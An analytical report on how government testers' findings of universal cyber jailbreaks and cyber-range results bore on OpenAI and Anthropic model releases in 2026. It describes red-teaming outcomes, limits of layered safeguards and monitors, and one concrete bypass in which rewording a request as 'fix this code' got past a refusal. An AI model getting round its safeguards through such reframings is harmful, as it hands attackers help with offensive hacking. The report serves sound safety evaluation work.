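A company can repair every flaw that government testers report and still release a model with weak safeguards, because the testers may have found only a few of them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in both models' safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. It expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to reveal more jailbreaks similar to those it had reported.

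### Blocked attacks, closed classes and retested products

Anthropic's repairs in 2025 included patches for single attacks and a redesign meant to stop a whole class of attacks. Engineers can test a patch for a single attack by replaying that attack.

Closing a class of attack is harder than blocking a single attack, because other attacks that rely on the same weakness must also fail, including ones nobody has written yet. No number of trials can prove that a class is closed. The best available evidence is that skilled testers who know about the fix have tried to get around it and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

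Retesting the final product means attacking the exact version that customers will get. Engineers may adjust the several parts of a model's safeguards until shortly before launch, and a wrong setting can undo a fix that worked in earlier tests. ChatGPT Agent's configuration flaws in 2025 were errors of this kind.

Testers who replay only the original attack on the final product can confirm that it is blocked, but they learn little about other attacks of the same class. Even if a developer blocks the whole class of attacks on a prototype, a configuration error at launch can make the product vulnerable to them again.

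### GPT-5.5: a final version that AISI could not check

AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with a set of malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. The jailbreak made the model produce prohibited material for every request in the set, including during multi-step tasks.

OpenAI "subsequently made several updates to the safeguard stack", but did not describe them. AISI then tried to check whether the final configuration worked, but could not because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model on 23 April without that confirmation.

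In the card, OpenAI also stated that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks found in tests by private organisations. It gave no such assurance about AISI's jailbreak, so readers cannot tell whether that attack still worked on launch day. It may well have failed, since the private testers found that later configurations resisted methods that had beaten earlier ones, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it did.

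Rerunning a known jailbreak should take much less time than inventing one, so a corrected version and a short delay might have been enough to check the original attack, though not the whole class. OpenAI did not explain in the card why it launched without this check. On the scale of evidence, GPT-5.5 reaches only the level at which a change followed the finding, because OpenAI's word "subsequently" gives the order of events but not the cause.

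### GPT-5.6: universal jailbreaks in every round

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes "several rounds" of testing with AISI but does not give the number. AISI reported jailbreaks, and OpenAI improved the system in response.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks by itself, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI often developed a jailbreak within hours. The jailbreaks also did not appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive cyber ability. That makes them more serious than the one FAR.AI found in GPT-5 a year earlier, which made the model's answers much worse.

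OpenAI said that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. It was less guarded about the four private testing organisations that had had access since 3 June, stating that it had mitigated all of their findings before launch. OpenAI also disclosed that AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The results of the successive rounds support AISI's view. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, which should have been difficult if OpenAI's changes after the previous round had fixed the whole class of weaknesses. Finding them may still have become harder each time, but OpenAI did not publish how long AISI needed in each round, which would have shown whether the fixes were making progress.

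OpenAI promised further testing with AISI after the launch. When OpenAI added new results on prompt injection to the online card on 3 August, it did not change the passage about AISI's jailbreaks. By late October, AISI had listed no separate report on GPT-5.6's safeguards among its publications.

OpenAI documented its blocking of one jailbreak well. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further repairs. These figures are good evidence that OpenAI blocked that attack, but they do not cover attacks that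 the search missed.

### OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI acknowledged that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. The system card only summarizes that report, so outsiders cannot tell how much AISI's warning affected the decision.

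In OpenAI's tests, Sol could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. A jailbreak would therefore help an attacker with only parts of such an attack. This limit reduces the worst danger but not every danger. OpenAI also designed its safeguards to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking poorly defended targets on a large scale.

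OpenAI then argued that severe harm requires a long chain of successful steps. Useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each exchange needed a new jailbreak, the effort required would grow exponentially. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system missed 19.4% of high-risk cyber activity. If misses were independent, an attacker who needed three prohibited answers would get all three less than 1% of the time (0.194³ ≈ 0.7%).

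But the misses are not independent under a universal jailbreak, because an attack that gets one request through will probably get the next one through too. AISI's jailbreaks let the model finish long tasks. The argument about chains is therefore strong against someone who can trick the model only once, but much weaker against the kind of jailbreak AISI found. OpenAI accepted this distinction, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

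The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), thought that this focus left a gap. He wrote that a jailbreak can be broad without being universal, and that a single turn with the model could last for hours or days, so an attacker might need only a few jailbreaks for a serious piece of work. He agreed that making attackers break the safeguards repeatedly would help a lot, provided that they could not automate the process.

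Another premise is that the safeguards have several layers. Like GPT-5, GPT-5.6 has trained refusals, a monitor and account bans, which now cover cyber misuse as well as biological misuse. On Sol and Terra, new classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity as it generates an answer, and can pause the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

According to OpenAI, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure doesn't measure the share of real attacks stopped, and OpenAI conceded that a stricter filter also blocks more harmless work. Without its other safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5, and the monitor performed about as well as before. More fundamentally, having several layers adds little protection if one attack gets past them all, and a jailbreak that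 lets the model finish a long prohibited task has to get past every layer that works in real time.

Account bans work more slowly, and AISI's results may not reflect them. OpenAI had disabled bans for AISI's testers in 2025 and did not say whether it did so again for GPT-5.6. An ordinary attacker might lose several accounts while developing a jailbreak. Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI could also read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. A jailbreak that took AISI hours might take an outsider much longer. Mowshowitz called the monitor "far from perfect" but still a good next step if users do not get unlimited attempts.

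OpenAI also relied on finding and fixing jailbreaks after launch. It planned to run automated attacks continuously and had a rapid response team for new reports. These measures can only help with jailbreaks that OpenAI learns about. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using simple methods that were already public. With that many jailbreaks, blocking them one at a time may do little to slow a determined attacker.

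OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, offers some evidence of progress against whole classes of attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built a similar set of tests from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half of the prompts in that set came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. Refusing those prompts is better evidence that OpenAI has blocked a whole class of attack than refusing familiar ones. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing fail against Astra, which guards against old weaknesses returning in a new product.

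OpenAI's last argument for releasing GPT-5.6 was that it could help defenders. The company's tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at using them in real attacks. If so, wide access would let defenders repair their systems before attackers caught up, though OpenAI warned that this opportunity might narrow as models improved. The company reserved the most sensitive abilities for verified security professionals and left everyday security work open to all users.

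Mowshowitz largely agreed, provided the safeguards made Sol very useful for defence and hard to use for attack. In that case, he thought a quick release would probably improve cybersecurity worldwide. He concluded that all three models could be released without delay, partly because he judged Sol well below Anthropic's Claude Mythos in offensive ability. But he was reviewing the card for a limited preview in June, when only customers approved by the White House had access, and he did not discuss AISI's jailbreaks. The jailbreaks bear directly on his condition because they show that experts with inside information could get Sol to do offensive work within hours, though they don't show how hard it would be for a criminal without that information.

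### How long experts need to break safeguards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes reports how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, that time increased 40-fold between two unnamed models released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives both times, along with several others. The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's system cards.

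| Published | System tested | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier of two models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| December 2025 | One model, two kinds of request | Non-biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | The same model | Biological | 5 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
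| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often "within hours" |

These figures do not form a single trend. The 40-fold increase applies only to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The British government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, without mentioning that limit alongside the figure. The two results from 2026 concern cyber misuse. The GPT-5.6 result is too vague to show whether its safeguards took more or less time to break than GPT-5.5's. AISI had not published a second trends report by late October 2026.

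The six hours needed for GPT-5.5 far exceed the 10 minutes AISI once needed for a non-biological request to an unnamed model. The two results are hard to compare, because they came from different tests and the 10-minute request may have had nothing to do with hacking. Still, the difference may mean companies have begun to defend against cyber misuse as seriously as biological misuse.

The choice of models could also account for some of the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours. AISI found that two recent models from different companies differed more than tenfold in the time needed for the same kind of misuse. It did not say whether the two models in the 40-fold comparison came from the same company. If they did not, much of the increase could reflect a difference between companies rather than a general improvement in safeguards over six months.

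The two tests also involved different work. In the quicker one, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while in the slower one, the expert had to invent a new attack. If a company blocked one well-known jailbreak and changed nothing else, the time needed could jump from minutes to hours, even though the rest of its safeguards would be no stronger. The quicker attack worked on 98% of requests and the slower one on 89%, so the two times are for similar but not identical results.

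The time an expert takes also depends on chance, because a good idea may come in the first hour or the tenth. AISI published only one time for each model, with no range from repeated attempts. Testers' access also affects the result, and AISI did not publish the conditions of the two tests in enough detail for outsiders to compare them.

Other factors could instead hide real progress, because testers gain experience and their tools improve. If experts with better tools need as long as before to find a jailbreak, the safeguards have probably become stronger. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described attackers and defenders as developing together. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

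Another measure is the cost of an attack. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) on 29 July. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000, while the costs for the four models varied more than a hundredfold. This result is much more favorable to Sol than AISI's, since an eight-hour day of expert work would cost only $4,000 even at $500 an hour. Both results could still be accurate, because FAR.AI published its results after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks that AISI reported. FAR.AI also tested several companies' models in the same way, so it may not have been able to see inside the safeguards as AISI could.

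AISI tested one alternative explanation, that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. Using data from a public competition to attack AI agents, it found that models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attacks. That result fits Davies's explanation that safeguards improve when companies invest in them.

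## Capability results, company risk ratings and limited release

Developers can use government capability tests as evidence when they set a model's risk rating and decide who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected partners. A few days later AISI published results that partly supported the company's concern. In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, which supported a rating OpenAI had already given them. The government's results agreed with the companies' judgements both times, so it is hard to tell whether the results influenced any decision.

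### From a test result to a release decision

A developer's safety policy defines levels of dangerous capability in advance. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level and a Critical level above it. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

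Company staff then gather evidence about which level the model has reached. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began with automated tests. The model got full marks on one set of 41 known browser flaws, though OpenAI warned that it might have remembered some from training. OpenAI's security experts also had the model attack real software under supervision but without hints. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Finally, Irregular, a private security company, ran its own tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

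OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model it rates Critical even when only the company's own staff use it. After OpenAI determined that Astra might reach that level, it encrypted copies of the model, monitored its work and paused projects that did not comply with the new rules.

As with GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserved more sensitive security work for vetted professionals, through a programme called Daybreak. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for a program that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, while the version for vetted users completed 92%.

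A company can use a government test result as evidence for its risk rating, alongside its own tests. The result can also arrive while the company is choosing safeguards, or after the release, when it may confirm the rating or give the company a reason to revise it. In each case the developer still makes the decision, as OpenAI's leaders did for Astra.

A test confirms a rating when its result supports the level the developer has chosen and the level stays the same. Confirmation can matter a great deal if the developer was unsure and would otherwise have chosen a different level. If the developer had already decided, confirmation mainly affects how much other people trust the rating.

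### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to a group of partners working on cyber defence, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. According to Airbus Protect (2026), a cybersecurity business, Anthropic restricted the model because of its claimed ability to carry out complex, multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure "the world's most critical software".

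Within days, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours.

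Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, because three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is better evidence of an advance, since it also counts progress in the failed attempts.

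The range was easier than many real networks. It had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use. The model also started with access to the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, though it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial ones.

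These limits could also lead to an underestimate. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and performance was still improving at the cap.

### Whether AISI's tests prompted the restriction

The dates rule out one version of this claim, that AISI's published report prompted the restriction. Anthropic announced the model and the restriction together on 7 April, and AISI published its findings "days after", according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*.

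AISI's private results might have influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote that AISI had early access to the model, so its testers could have told Anthropic their findings before the announcement. But AISI's report does not give the dates of its tests or mention the restriction, so early access shows only that AISI had an opportunity to influence Anthropic.

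Anthropic probably needed weeks to recruit partners and arrange Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million. If so, it had decided on some form of limited release well before 7 April, and AISI's results could have prompted that decision only if they arrived even earlier. The results could more easily have influenced details, such as how many partners got the model or how long the restriction lasted.

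The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggests that a strong result in government testing does not by itself lead to a restricted release. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's cyberattack tests and, like that model, failed on Cooling Tower. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

This comparison is limited because the companies have different policies and safeguards. OpenAI had already built protections for models with High cyber capability. It first applied them to a general-purpose model in March, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Anthropic may also have had evidence of abilities that AISI's tests did not measure, such as finding flaws in widely used software. But if Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of such evidence, AISI's tests would again be a less likely cause.

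Epoch AI noted that sceptics cited GPT-5.5 to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since the rival model did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly counter this argument because they show that Mythos Preview was a real advance on earlier models, but they don't show that it was uniquely dangerous for long. AISI was well placed to judge because it had tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors on the same tasks.

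In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before. Anthropic was still describing Mythos as too powerful for general release, so the new result gave it another reason to keep the restriction. AISI's tests more plausibly reinforced the restriction than prompted it, though even then they would have confirmed what Anthropic already thought.

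### AISI's hardest cyber range

By the autumn AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months designing, building and securing a new range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

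*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in the Zero Energy range, so any successful model had to find its own way through.

| Model | Result | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
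|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results are much more consistent than Mythos Preview's were on The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 independent runs.

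The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Some of the conditions made the task easier. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords or other credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer possible ways in.

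The test was also harder because the models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. AISI thought the models could probably do more than the results showed. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

Because the safeguards were off, the results cannot show how much help a criminal would get from the public version.

### What a confirmation adds after release

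AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had settled on that rating well before AISI published anything.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and rates it Critical |
| 10 to 13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
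| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and rates it Critical |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results for both models |

In August, OpenAI based its provisional view on its own preliminary evaluations. When it explained the final rating for GPT-6 Astra in September, it cited automated tests, its own experts and Irregular, but no government cyber test.

It is less clear whether AISI's results affected OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI finished testing the model four days before the launch, so OpenAI could have had the results in time. But OpenAI had already rated the previous Astra Critical and considered the new one more capable at cybersecurity, so only a surprising result would have led it to choose a lower rating. OpenAI also rated the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, although AISI's report on Zero Energy does not cover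 that model. Evidently, OpenAI could rate a model Critical without a published result from the range.

The test might have affected the safeguards instead. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI told *The Guardian* that, after AISI tested the pre-release model, the company launched it with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's system card, the company had noticed that its new models resisted jailbreaks less well and had adjusted what they would refuse. It may have tightened the safeguards for that reason alone, or partly because of the test.

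AISI's result did add to the evidence for the rating, because the outside evidence about hardened targets was weak before December. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* described a model that could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in real systems, but not one that could defeat fully hardened targets. Astra had solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own experts had seen it defeat a hardened browser and operating system, but readers had only the company's word for that.

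AISI's test is relevant to the second of OpenAI's two conditions, a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The models had only a broad goal, and the network, which outside experts had reviewed, contained no planted route for them to find. However, the setup error meant that the models began with a foothold and skipped the initial break-in, so the test is better evidence that they can move through a hardened network than that they can get into one. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

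Independent evidence is useful even when nobody expects it to change a company's rating of its model. The highest rating commits a company to expensive safeguards, so a company that gives it has little reason to hide the danger, but it might exaggerate the danger to advertise the model's power. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of doing this with Mythos Preview. A test by a government body makes exaggeration a less likely explanation for the rating. It can also prompt people outside the company to act. After AISI published its results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin reported.

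GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to solve Zero Energy also supports OpenAI's decision to rate the model High rather than Critical, though less strongly. If Sol had solved it, OpenAI would have had to explain why a model already in public use did not deserve the Critical rating. However, AISI could not rule out that a more determined attempt would have succeeded.

### Whether a government result has ever moved a rating

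There seems to be no clear public case in which a government result changed a developer's rating. The Astra ratings were already at the top of OpenAI's scale, so AISI's result could not have raised them. For Mythos Preview, the public evidence concerns who got access and does not show that a rating changed after AISI's tests.

Part of the explanation may be that developers often choose the higher risk level when they are unsure, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. If a government test then finds a dangerous capability, the level stays the same because the company has already acted as if the model had it.

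Lowering a model's risk rating is difficult because a failed attempt at a task may understate what the model can do. A cautious developer would therefore want several thorough tests, and probably an explanation of what the model lacked, before relaxing any safeguards.

A government test result is most likely to raise a model's risk rating when the developer has confidently chosen a lower level and the testers find something its staff missed. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If a model solves the range after its developer has rated it well below the level OpenAI chose for Astra, the developer will have to revise or defend the rating. Companies define their levels differently, so the same result would not automatically justify the same rating.

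## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut the model off for everyone until 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading model. A finding by Amazon researchers, not a government test, prompted the order. Government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and CAISI tested a strengthened version before the model returned.

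### Tests before the launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared Claude Mythos Preview. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers on Fable 5 detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many harmless ones.

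Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes AISI's summary of its tests on the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, but they were working on changes that might achieve this. AISI described the results as interim and the product of a "compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

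In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and that AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and did not mention AISI's progress. Both statements may be accurate, since AISI's jailbreak was unreliable on long tasks. But readers of only the later statement would not learn that government testers had got partway to a universal jailbreak in a few days.

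Private testers had less success. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, only two that each worked on a single task. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker, which succeeded in getting it to do 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore probably much stronger than those on earlier models, though they did not completely stop AISI.

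The American government's results are harder to find. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government in the weeks before launch to attack the safeguards, but its account of those tests in the system card does not mention CAISI. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected. If that is right, no government test before the launch led American officials to ask for a delay.

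### What Amazon's researchers found

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around one of Fable 5's refusals within two days of the model's launch. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they were testing the model at the White House's request or on their own initiative.

Anthropic gave the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

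*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model must find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could ask it to fix a program to learn where the program is weak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

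Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the result. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, naming several models that could review code in the same way, but most signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris had read it and agreed with them. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted. The technique was also simple enough for outsiders to try on other models, so a false claim would have been risky for Anthropic.

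### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the technique promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan reported that he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

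Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the models.

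The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NewsTimes (2026). American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

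The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence services might use, although his order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and gets an answer has not received the model itself, and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

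### The government's reasons

According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Another source told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. On this account, the government was responding both to the warning and to how Anthropic handled it. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, thought the issue was serious but easy to resolve.

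Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. The government had approved the company's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos Preview. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

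This history helps to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had got around a refusal in Fable 5, but that was little reason to restrict Mythos 5, which was meant to do hacking work for approved partners. Worries about who those partners were would have been a stronger reason.

The administration's critics suspected a different motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours regulating AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether national security was driving the decision (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

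In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a different account. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

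Kessler did not tell Congress when CAISI had assessed the model or what it had found, and S&P Global reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's call. Less than a day passed between that call and the 90-minute deadline, which left little time for a new evaluation. CAISI might have assessed the model before launch, but that would make it hard to explain why the government did not object until Amazon called. Most likely, Amazon's report triggered the order, and existing worries about the model and its developer made officials quick to act.

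### Partial approval and return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first round of talks ended without a deal. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei took a less active role to reduce friction, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place to keep the model from the wrong people, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

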